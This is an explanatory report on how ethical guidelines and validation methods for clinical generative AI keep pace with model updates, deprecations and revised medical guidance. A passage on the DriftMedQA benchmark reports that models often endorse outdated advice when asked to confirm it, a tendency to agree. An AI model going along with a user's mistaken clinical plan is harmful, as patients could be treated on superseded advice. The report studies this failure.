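# Ethical and validation frameworks for generative AI in healthcare, and whether they keep pace with new models

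## What clinical generative AI is and what its guidelines cover

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to open-ended requests. In healthcare, it drafts doctors' consultation notes and radiology reports, answers patients' questions about symptoms and test results, and suggests diagnoses to clinicians. Most of these tools appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Health agencies, medical associations, journals and regulators have since issued guidance on them or adapted older guidance. They face a difficulty that drug regulators mostly do not, because an approved drug stays the same molecule, while companies replace the models underlying these tools every few months.

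### From language model to clinical product

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers, that its developers train on a very large body of text. In training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right token more probable. Further training on example answers and human ratings makes the network follow instructions. To produce an answer, the software computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It does not look up facts at any point in this loop. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains in its discussion paper *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that the output reflects learned relationships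 between words or pixels, some of which come from material unrelated to the medical question. This is why models produce hallucinations, false content that can read just as well as true content.

This also means that the same question can get different answers. The software usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If a model midway through a sentence about a sore throat gives "viral" a probability of 0.7 and "bacterial" 0.3, about three runs in ten will continue from "bacterial", and every later word will depend on that choice. Developers can remove all or nearly all of the randomness, but the answer can still change with the wording. *AI in Healthcare*, a briefing from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, warns that identical facts can yield different diagnoses when the instructions change. The answer can also change because of a longer conversation,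 a different document in the patient's file, or an update that the model's maker installed between the two questions. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a tool is reliable, and a serious test needs repeated runs and reworded cases.

A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build specific products. These products include more than the model. For example, the suite for hospitals that OpenAI (2026) launched on 8 January 2026 is built on the company's GPT-5.2 models. A retrieval layer searches medical studies and guidelines and gives the model the relevant passages, so that the answer can cite them. Another connection brings in the hospital's own policies and care pathways. Templates contain standing instructions for common documents such as discharge summaries, and clinicians see a workspace with access controls. Each layer can change independently, so a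 hospital that rewrites its sepsis pathway can alter the answers without any change to the model.

The model and the product built on it often come from different companies, an arrangement the FDA paper describes as usual. Abridge and Ambience, for example, sell note-writing software built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare three days after OpenAI's launch. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, reported that it connects Claude models to US insurance-coverage rules, diagnosis codes and the PubMed index of medical papers. Elation Health, which sells patient-record software, has built Claude into its product, according to HLTH's *OpenAI and Anthropic Spotlight Governance Risks as Generative AI Enters Healthcare* (2026).

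### The main uses

Note-writing tools, or ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the record of it. Singapore General Hospital built one, Note Buddy, from speech recognition software and OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The software transcribes the conversation, the model turns the transcript into a note using a template the doctor has set up, and the doctor corrects the draft and copies it into the record. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 169 consultations by nine doctors, with observers in the room. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and the share of the consultation that doctors spent looking at the patient rose from 70% to 77%. Total time per patient did not change significantly. All nine doctors were experienced users who chose which sessions to have observed, so the result is closer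 to a best case than an average. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, gave a scribe to over 7,000 physicians and estimated a similarly modest saving of about one minute per visit, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. Scribes interpret as well as transcribe, and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a narrative review, warns that the draft can omit a detail, attribute a statement to the wrong person, or contain something nobody said.

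Patient-facing chatbots answer patients directly, with no clinician in between. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI opened to a small group of users on 7 January 2026, lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) includes the sample question "How's my cholesterol trending?" Anthropic's version works through HealthEx, a company that gathers a patient's records from different providers, and fetches only the categories of information likely to be relevant to the question, such as medications or recent lab reports.

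Clinical decision support advises health professionals. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, used an OpenAI model to assist its clinicians during routine visits. OpenAI reports that a study there found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. In the United States, the best-known example is OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature and, according to the Hastings Center, reaches 40% of US physicians.

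Northwestern Medicine in Chicago trained a model on its own archive to draft a report for any plain X-ray within seconds. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with the draft against the same number reported without it. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Colleagues rated a sample of 800 reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and found no difference in accuracy. The model has roughly 200 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The hospital owns it, so no outsider can suddenly replace it, unlike most of the tools described here.

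### How many people use it

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% use at least one AI application professionally, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's summary gives a figure of over 80% because it also counts the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offers. The most common use is summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. Physicians also use AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%), draft replies to patients (19%) and help with diagnosis (17%). The survey asked about AI in general, so some of the diagnostic tools are probably older, non-generative software. When asked what would help them adopt such tools, 88% rated it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and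 monitor it over time.

Estimates of how many patients use AI for health information depend on the question asked. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found in May 2026 that 29% of American adults did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. An earlier KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), put use at any time in the past year at 32%. A West Health-Gallup survey from late 2025, reported in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), put use at a quarter. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, over 230 million people worldwide were asking ChatGPT about health each week in January 2026, and over 300 million by July. That July announcement opened the health features to all US adults. It said the features ran on GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6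 Sol for paying ones, whereas six months earlier the company had been selling hospitals GPT-5.2.

### Four kinds of rule

People speak loosely of "guidelines" for all this, but the word covers instruments with different authors and very different force.

| Kind of rule | Who issues it | Whether it binds | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical guidelines | Health agencies, medical associations, bioethics institutes | Not by itself; an employer or licensing board may adopt it | Conduct: consent, privacy, fairness, responsibility for errors |
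| Validation standards | Researchers, professional societies, standards bodies, AI companies | Rarely, unless a regulator or buyer insists on it | How to test a tool, and what result is good enough |
| Reporting checklists | Groups of researchers and journal editors | Only where a journal enforces it | What a published study must disclose |
| Device law | Legislatures, with regulators such as the FDA to apply it | Yes | Which products a maker may sell for a medical purpose, and on what evidence |

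The Hastings Center treats privacy and informed consent as the most basic ethical concern about ambient scribes. Singapore General Hospital does not seek explicit consent from patients when doctors routinely use Note Buddy, an ambient scribe. The hospital reasons that the tool only supports documentation and stores no audio. Both positions are defensible, and ethical guidelines cannot settle the disagreement because they are not binding.

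Validation standards are weak in a different way, because anyone can write one. OpenAI evaluates its health models on HealthBench, a benchmark (a fixed, reusable set of test cases with a scoring method) for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. HealthBench is a more realistic test than exam questions, but OpenAI designed it and reports its own scores on it.

Reporting checklists, such as CONSORT-AI for randomised trials and TRIPOD-LLM for studies of language models, apply to papers rather than products. A study can satisfy every item even if the tool it describes is bad or no longer on sale. Only device law can keep a product off the market, and it covers fewer products than most people would guess.

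### Intended use

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, which is the maker's purpose as shown by labelling, advertising and similar statements. How customers actually use it matters much less. In its launch text for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and also invites people to connect their lab results and ask what the results mean.

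Software for administrative work, such as insurance paperwork, is generally not a medical device. Since 2016, US law has also excluded from that category some decision-support software for health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Foundation models are typically not devices either, because their makers do not offer them for a specific medical purpose. A company that builds a tumour-detection product on a foundation model may need FDA authorisation for the product, while the underlying model remains ordinary commercial software.

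There is a reasonable case for drawing the line this way. A general model can discuss cholesterol, tax law and cooking, and a regulator that treated every possible use as an intended one would have to review all of it. Medical textbooks have never needed clearance. But harm depends on how people actually use a model. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 27% of those who had recently used AI for health information said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, so some of them were probably using the chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. The FDA paper raises a further problem for products that are clearly devices. When a tool can respond to almost anything, it is hard to establish the limits of its intended use, which the regulator needs to know to judge the risk.

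### What "keeping pace" means

We can test the vague complaint that rules lag behind technology by measuring three intervals: the time between model releases, the time between a model's release and the first sound evidence about it, and the time between revisions of a rule.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) puts the release interval at six to nine months. As a close substitute for the evidence interval, it measures the time from the release of the newest model a study names to the study's publication, across 11,628 records of medical research on language models. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. For randomised trials, the strongest design, the median was 21 months. At the paper's release interval, that means the typical trial describes a model two to three and a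 half generations old; the paper's direct count for trials was 2.8. Only 2.5% of the records used a randomised, controlled or prospective design, so little of this literature is sound in the sense that matters for patients.

These figures probably overstate the wait for the first good study of a given model, because they average early and late studies together, but it is hard to dispute that studies lag behind models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 evaluations of language models, many of them medical. Among those published in 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did. Gabashvili adds that a successor's release does not make the old finding wrong or mean that the new model is better at the same task. Note Buddy is typical. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the observers finished their work in May 2025, and the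 paper appeared at the end of March 2026, 22 months after the model.

Evidence keeps pace if it arrives while people are still using the model it describes. A hospital can allow more time for this through version pinning, which means fixing a product to one dated version of a model so that the model changes only when someone decides to change it. The hospital can do this at least until the model's maker retires that version.

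Some rules need no revision when a model changes, so comparing how often rules are revised with how often models are released is only a start. A duty to tell patients that software drafted their note still applies after any number of releases, as does a requirement to repeat the original tests after every update. But a rule that approves a tool based on one version's test scores loses its basis when that version is replaced. If the next revision is three years away, four to six generations of models will be released before then.

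## How models change after they have been tested

When a hospital validates a generative AI tool, it tests a particular version of a model, a set of instructions, the documents the model draws on, and the medical guidance in force at the time. All four can change afterwards. The model's developer can replace the version, alter it or switch it off. The product's vendor or the hospital can rewrite the instructions and documents. Guideline committees can revise the medical guidance, usually without knowing which software depends on the old advice.

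### Replacement by a newer model

The vendor usually starts an upgrade by changing the model name in its software. Hospitals find out if the vendor tells them, and a doctor may notice only that the notes read a little differently.

Most upgrades raise scores. *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced Performance* reports that GPT-4o got 69.8% right on a 106-question radiology training exam, compared with 58.5% for its predecessor, GPT-4, in an earlier study. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found that accuracy improved almost uniformly across topics from GPT-4o to GPT-5. For Google's Gemini, however, the first version's score on a topic did not help predict Gemini 2.5's score on the same topic.

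Answers written for patients may also have improved. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in December 2024 (GPT-4o) and August 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna). Two urologists judged each answer against the European guideline current at the time. The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57, a difference that could be chance. None of the original 53 got worse, but with so few answers, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as about 6%. Four of the eight answers that were wrong in 2024 were still misleading in 2026, including one that described radiotherapy as appropriate in too many cases. The urologists knew which version had written each answer, which could have biased their ratings.

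An updated model can score higher on average and still get questions wrong that it used to get right, because the average depends only on how many answers are right.

| Type of question | Cases | Old model right | New model right | Errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common infections | 600 | 480 | 540 | 70 | 10 |
| Routine prescriptions | 300 | 240 | 264 | 34 | 10 |
| Drugs in pregnancy | 100 | 90 | 78 | 3 | 15 |
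| All | 1,000 | 810 | 882 | 107 | 35 |

In the table, the new model is more accurate overall (88.2%, up from 81.0%) but less accurate on drugs in pregnancy, the topic on which the old model was most reliable. Anyone who compared only the totals would miss this decline and upgrade. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the probability that the new model is wrong, given that the old one was right. Here the rate is 35 out of 810, or 4.3%, overall, and 15 out of 90, or 16.7%, for pregnancy. Such errors are probably more dangerous than one would expect from their number, because clinicians check a tool less on topics where it has always been right.

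Real upgrades produce flips at similar rates. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge search results, a non-medical task. With one set of instructions, moving from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgements that the older version had got right. Going back would have lost 21.8% of the newer version's correct judgements, so refusing the upgrade would have been the worse choice. *No Universal Signal* found no general way to predict which cases will flip, so a vendor has to rerun the old test cases and compare the answers one by one.

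Sometimes old tests will not run on a new model. Testers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero so that repeated runs agree. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept custom temperature values. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. A hospital whose protocol relied on a temperature of zero has to design a new protocol, probably with more repeated runs.

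### Changes under an unchanged name

A developer can also change which version of a model a name refers to. Many models have both a dated name, which refers to one fixed version (a snapshot), and an undated name, which the developer can point at a newer version at any time. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI redirected the undated name of a small speech-to-text model, GPT-4o mini Transcribe, from its March 2025 version to one from December 2025. Any software that used the undated name switched to the December version that day, without its vendor changing anything.

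The *Changelog* announced the switch, so developers who read that page would have known about it, but a clinic whose scribe used the model would not have known unless the vendor passed the news on. Small transcription errors can have large effects later. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recorded a patient's death because the speech recognition software had produced a word that sounds like the Chinese for "dead".

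Patients who use a chatbot directly have even less control over which model they use. OpenAI offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that refers to whichever model is currently in ChatGPT, and the *Changelog* lists five releases or updates under that name between May and October 2026. OpenAI recommends that developers use other models for finished products, but most patients get whatever is current.

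Bug fixes also change models after release. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their image understanding and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. When it fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it told customers they did not need to do anything. Both fixes improved the models, but a hospital that had tested GPT-5.4 on scanned referral letters in the model's first week would have had results for a slightly different system.

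Researchers measure such changes by asking a model the same questions on different dates. In the best-known radiology example, Mitul Gupta and colleagues at the University of Texas gave four chatbots the same radiology exam questions each month from November 2023 to January 2024. Health Imaging's *Experts highlight 'significant concerns' with fluctuating accuracy of popular large language models* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell by around 8%, Claude's rose by 3%, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard went up and down.

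Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4 over a longer period. They gave it transcripts of follow-up calls from a trial of heart scans and had it record whether each patient had died, been in hospital, had surgery or taken medication. They repeated the test on three dates, using calls from one hospital.

| GPT-4 tested in | Agreement with human reviewers | True events caught (sensitivity) | Non-events correctly ruled out (specificity) |
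|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Overall agreement was almost the same at the end as at the start, but the mix of errors had changed. The share of true events that the model missed rose from 3.9% to 8.3%, while false alarms fell from 9.2% to 2.5%. A trial team that tracked only overall agreement would have missed this change.

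Some of the change measured in studies like these is noise. *AI in respiratory care* describes a test in which ChatGPT-5 answered 60 yes-or-no questions on each of seven days. It got between 54 and 58 right each day, a spread of almost seven percentage points with no trend. The drop Gupta found over three monthly runs could be partly noise. The ten-point fall in specificity that Shi and colleagues measured is too large to be explained this way, and it also occurred by January 2024. Telling noise from real change in daily use takes statistical monitoring.

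Repeat tests of newer models tend to be only a short time apart. Atlanoğlu and Gedik (2026), in *Large language models in radiology exams*, put 100 questions to several models twice, a week apart. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's answers agreed closely between the two rounds, while those of ChatGPT-5 and Grok-4 agreed only moderately. A week is long enough to measure randomness but will usually miss an update. In oncology, *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* compared GPT-4o's treatment suggestions for cancer patients in August 2024 and August 2025. The mean score rose from 0.5 to 0.88 under the same model name. The comparison used four cases, so it shows little more than that a model can also improve while its name stays the same.

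### Retirement and the limits of version pinning

The standard defence against unannounced changes is version pinning, in which the vendor's software requests a dated version by its full name. Pinning works only while that version is available, and developers retire versions to free computing capacity for new ones.

The table gives dates from the two companies' pages as of November and early December 2026. For GPT-4o and the Claude models, the first date is the one in the version's name, which can be some days before public release.

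| Model | Release or version date | Retirement announced | Shutdown | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 months |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 17 months |
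| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | None | None | |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | None | None | |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | None | None | |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul 2026 | None | None | |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | None | None | |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 Sep 2026 | None | None | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 months |
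| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 15 months |

From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released a new numbered model about every nine weeks. Bin Tareaf and colleagues give an interval of six to nine months, which can only hold for larger generational steps. For a hospital that pins a model version, how long the model stays available matters more, and that time is short compared with the time clinical research takes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a median delay of 21 months for randomised trials. With that delay, a trial of Claude Opus 4.1 would appear nine months after the model was retired. GPT-4o, on which Singapore General Hospital tested its Note Buddy scribe, has lasted unusually long, but its shutdown comes less than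 ten months after the study appeared.

The notice a developer gives before retiring a model determines how long a vendor has for retesting. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises 60 days, and gave 60 for Opus 4.5. A vendor can rerun a benchmark in that time, but it would struggle to repeat a study with real patients and get it through a hospital's review.

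Both companies email customers who are using a model that is about to be retired. Anthropic advises customers who use its models through a cloud platform to check that platform's dates, because some platforms set their own. Intermediary companies can also drop a model early. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot coding assistant offers models from several developers, announced on 31 July that it would remove Claude Opus 4.6 on 1 September, although Anthropic lists the model as available until at least February 2027. Clinical products built on other companies' models face the same risk, and the hospitals that use them may be the last to hear. Requests to a model fail after its shutdown date, which could stop an AI scribe in the middle of a clinic, but staff would at least notice at once.

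The replacement that a developer recommends can itself be withdrawn soon afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the March 2025 version of GPT-4o mini Transcribe on 20 January 2027, and recommended the December 2025 version instead. Five weeks later it announced that it would shut down the December version on 26 February 2027. A scribe vendor that waited until the first deadline to make the recommended switch would have 37 days before it had to switch again.

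Developers can also shut down the tools used with a model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both its system of stored, reusable instructions and its evaluation platform. Vendors that kept their instructions or tests there have had to move them, and may need new tools to test a replacement model.

There are a few ways to keep using a model when its developer retires it. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity that keeps a model running past its retirement date. Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3, which it has formally retired, to developers on request, but has not committed to doing so for every future model. The surest way is to run a model on computers that the hospital controls, as Northwestern Medicine does with its X-ray model. Shi and colleagues also took this approach, training a small openly available Chinese model, Qwen2-7B, on follow-up calls. It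 agreed with human reviewers 94.7% of the time, while GPT-4 reached at most 87.5% on the same calls. A hospital that does this has to maintain the model itself and forgoes the improvements that come with each commercial release.

### New instructions and documents

Vendors edit a product's standing instructions, and hospital staff edit its templates and load new care pathways. These are the easiest changes to make, and often nobody outside the team that makes them finds out. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can agree with the FDA in advance on some such changes, but most generative tools are not medical devices.

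*MedSkill-E²* (2026) measured the effect of rewriting the instructions for medical agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. For Atria-Dawn-Preview, the rewrite corrected 39 wrong answers and made four right ones wrong. But on 13 tasks that involved screening clinical studies, the model's score fell from 10 to 8, mostly because it misjudged which study designs were eligible. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 rose from 7 to 13 and GLM-5.2 from 4 to 13. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that vendors cannot assume instructions that help one model will help the next. Upgrading a model and rewriting its instructions could do harm in combination even if tests of each change alone found none.

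Adding documents can also make some answers worse. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models relevant guideline text alongside each question. All the models tested this way became better at endorsing current advice. But two small ones, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, became worse at rejecting outdated advice, and on one measure Llama-3-8B's self-contradiction rose from 0.45 to 0.70. When the researchers also trained the models to prefer current advice, that figure fell to 0.26.

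### Medicine moves on while the model stands still

A model with a fixed version and fixed instructions still goes out of date. When a guideline committee publishes a revision, specialists read it, but nobody notifies the people who maintain the software, because the software has not changed. Answers that were right at validation become wrong, and rerunning the original tests will not reveal this because the answer key predates the revision.

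Several groups have tried to measure how much outdated medical knowledge models contain. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned Cochrane reviews from 2000 to early 2024 into 16,501 questions, a set they call MedRevQA. Cochrane reviews pool the evidence on a medical question and are often repeated as new trials appear. Each MedRevQA question asks whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. For 512 of the questions, the MedChangeQA set, a later review had reached a different verdict from an earlier one. Eight models, the newest from January 2025, answered from memory. On the changed questions, they gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time.

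That range is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model guessing at random among three options would also pick the superseded verdict a third of the time, and the models did little better than guessing against the latest verdicts. The full set is better evidence, since average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before it. Vladika and colleagues also searched the published training text of one model, OLMo 2, and found that older reviews, which people have had longer to cite and copy, appear there more often than recent ones.

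Wu and colleagues ran a test closer to clinical use, checking whether models go along with old advice. Their benchmark, DriftMedQA, takes 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines current in February 2025, pairs each with a contrary version written by the researchers to stand in for outdated advice, and sets them in 4,290 patient scenarios. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice about 90% of the time but rejected the "outdated" version only 39.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B scored 92% and 28%. A model that agreed with everything would score 100% and 0%, so the benchmark probably measures a tendency to agree as much as stale knowledge. Because the outdated advice was invented, no model had learned it from a real guideline. But if a doctor asks a chatbot to confirm a plan learned ten years ago, it makes little difference to the patient why the chatbot agrees.

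Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff for a model, the date at which its training text ends, but this date may not cleanly separate what the model knows reliably from what it doesn't know. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* seems to support such a clean separation. The study generated 363 multiple-choice questions from the differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guideline. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training ended before the newer version, scored well below GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which were trained on later text and all scored above 90%. The study attributes the gap to fresher data, but the later models are also better in general, and the comparison does not fully separate the two explanations. COVID-19 treatment is also an unusual case, because so many people wrote about it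 so quickly.

Across medicine as a whole, the cutoff is much less sharp. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 questions built from 3,411 sequences of guidelines in which the same organisation had revised its advice on the same topic. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. It did no better than its predecessor GPT-4.1, which chose the current recommendation 71.1% of the time. Accuracy declined roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. The researchers suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text, an explanation that also fits OLMo 2. A model with a cutoff of June 2025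 may therefore not have absorbed the guidelines of spring 2025, and a hospital should expect the weakest answers on the most recent changes.

One remedy is to give the model the current guideline when it answers. Search tools helped only modestly on TempoMed-Bench, with effects ranging from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%. One difficulty is finding the right document. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) removed that difficulty by giving 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant text of the new guideline, for 1,709 real revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases, gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6%, and gave one that included every relevant part of the revision in 77.9%. Typical failures were omitting a condition on who should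 get the treatment, or making a firm recommendation where the guideline made a weak one.

Another model, GPT-5, did that grading, so two clinicians checked 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The sample was weighted towards difficult cases. Of the 144 answers that did not fully apply the revision, 61 were clinically wrong, and the rest were incomplete but acceptable. Even the best model, given the right text, was therefore wrong on about one in twelve revisions. A hospital that loads a revised guideline into its tool still needs to test the affected answers against a new answer key.

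## What the ethical guidelines ask for and how often they are revised

When a developer replaces a model, a hospital's test results for the old one lose much of their value. Ethical guidelines are less affected because few of them refer to a particular model, but they can still go out of date if a requirement is based on an assumption about what models can do or who uses them.

### The main guidelines

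The World Health Organization (WHO) published six principles for AI in health in June 2021, after its expert group had deliberated for eighteen months. Under these principles, AI should protect people's autonomy, promote well-being and safety, be transparent and explainable, leave someone responsible and accountable, be inclusive and equitable, and be responsive and sustainable. ChatGPT was released seventeen months after they were published. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) applies the principles to large multimodal models, generative models that can take in and produce several kinds of content, such as text and images. It makes over 40 recommendations, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

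WHO groups its recommendations by who can act on them. A developer trains the model, a provider builds a product on it, and a deployer, such as a hospital, uses the product. For a scribe like Abridge's, these would be OpenAI, Abridge and the hospital. WHO says developers should involve a range of people in the design, assess the effects on data protection and pay fair wages to the workers who label training data. Deployers should keep models out of unsuitable settings and warn users of known errors. Most of the recommendations are for governments. WHO wants them to assign a regulator to approve these models for health uses, require independent audits after release, and train health workers to use the models without deferring to them.

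WHO promised to update this guidance as the technology changed, but set no date. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) dates the guidance to 2025, but summarises the same six principles and mentions no revision. In June 2026, WHO's expert group still listed the large-model guidance without a successor. OpenAI alone had released at least eight models since January 2024. WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* describes a "significant pacing gap" between technology and the law. WHO's European office has appointed a ten-member advisory group on AI for an initial two years (WHO/Europe, 2025), and this group could propose revisions for that region.

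WHO published its newest work in this area, *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), in July and announced it in September (WHO, 2026). It is mainly for researchers and research ethics committees, the independent panels that review studies involving people. WHO found that only some countries had revised their research guidelines to account for AI, while AI research can become a commercial product in as little as 12 months. WHO also suggests that adapting a large multimodal model for local use could count as research, though some hospitals may regard it as setting up software. WHO calls the report's proposals a starting point and gives no date for revising them.

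Stefan Harrer, an Australian AI ethicist, published a framework of ten principles in the journal *eBioMedicine* in 2023. Harrer's employer, the research funder Digital Health CRC, describes it as guidance for developers, users and regulators. Several principles are more concrete than WHO's six. Developers should disclose all their sources of training data and clearly label anything that AI has generated. They should continually audit their tools against privacy, safety and performance standards, and share the results in databases. Harrer also wants AI to assist human decision makers without replacing them, and the law to settle who is liable for decisions made with AI's help.

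The TREGAI checklist (Transparent Reporting of Ethics for Generative AI) has a narrower purpose, which is to help researchers assess how fully a paper discusses ethical issues. It comes from *Generative artificial intelligence and ethical considerations in health care* (2024), a scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health* that mapped what researchers had written about the topic. The review found that ethical discussions of generative AI had not yet led to solutions that could be put into practice, and that they often neglected tools other than chatbots. Software that creates artificial medical images for research, for example, can resolve some ethical issues while raising others. The review proposes that journals build TREGAI into peer review. Like the reporting checklists for clinical studies, TREGAI assesses papers rather than products, though it might also help companies decide what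 to disclose about their products.

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019) stood for six years. Five annual general assemblies passed before the association adopted a replacement, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Under the new *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), AI should strengthen human judgement, not replace it, but may work independently on "specific, well-defined tasks" if humans remain accountable. The American Medical Association puts more weight on checking. *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI* (Lagasse, 2025) reports that the association wants physicians to take an active part in reviewing and validating AI outputs.

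| Guideline | Date | Main audience | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance on large multimodal models | January 2024 | Governments, developers, providers, deployers | Promised, with no date |
| WHO report on research ethics | July 2026 | Ethics committees, researchers, funders, journals, regulators | No date |
| Harrer's ten principles | 2023 | Developers, users, regulators | Journal article; an update needs a new paper |
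| TREGAI checklist | September 2024 | Researchers, peer reviewers, journals | Journal article; an update needs a new paper |
| World Medical Association statement | October 2025 | Physicians and health systems | Replaced the 2019 text after six years |

If new models are released every six to nine months, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues say, eight to twelve generations of models appeared while the World Medical Association's 2019 statement was in effect.

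### Disclosure to patients

WHO wants governments to require developers to label AI-generated content. In a clinic that uses an AI scribe, disclosure would mean telling patients before the consultation that software will record it, explaining where the recording goes, and letting them decline. If software drafts a reply to a patient, a line under the message saying so may be enough.

A written policy is weak evidence that any of this happens. An auditor could count how many of a random sample of recent messages carry the label, check records of what staff told patients, and ask some of those patients whether they knew software was involved. The last check matters most, because a notice on page four of a registration form satisfies the policy even if few patients read it.

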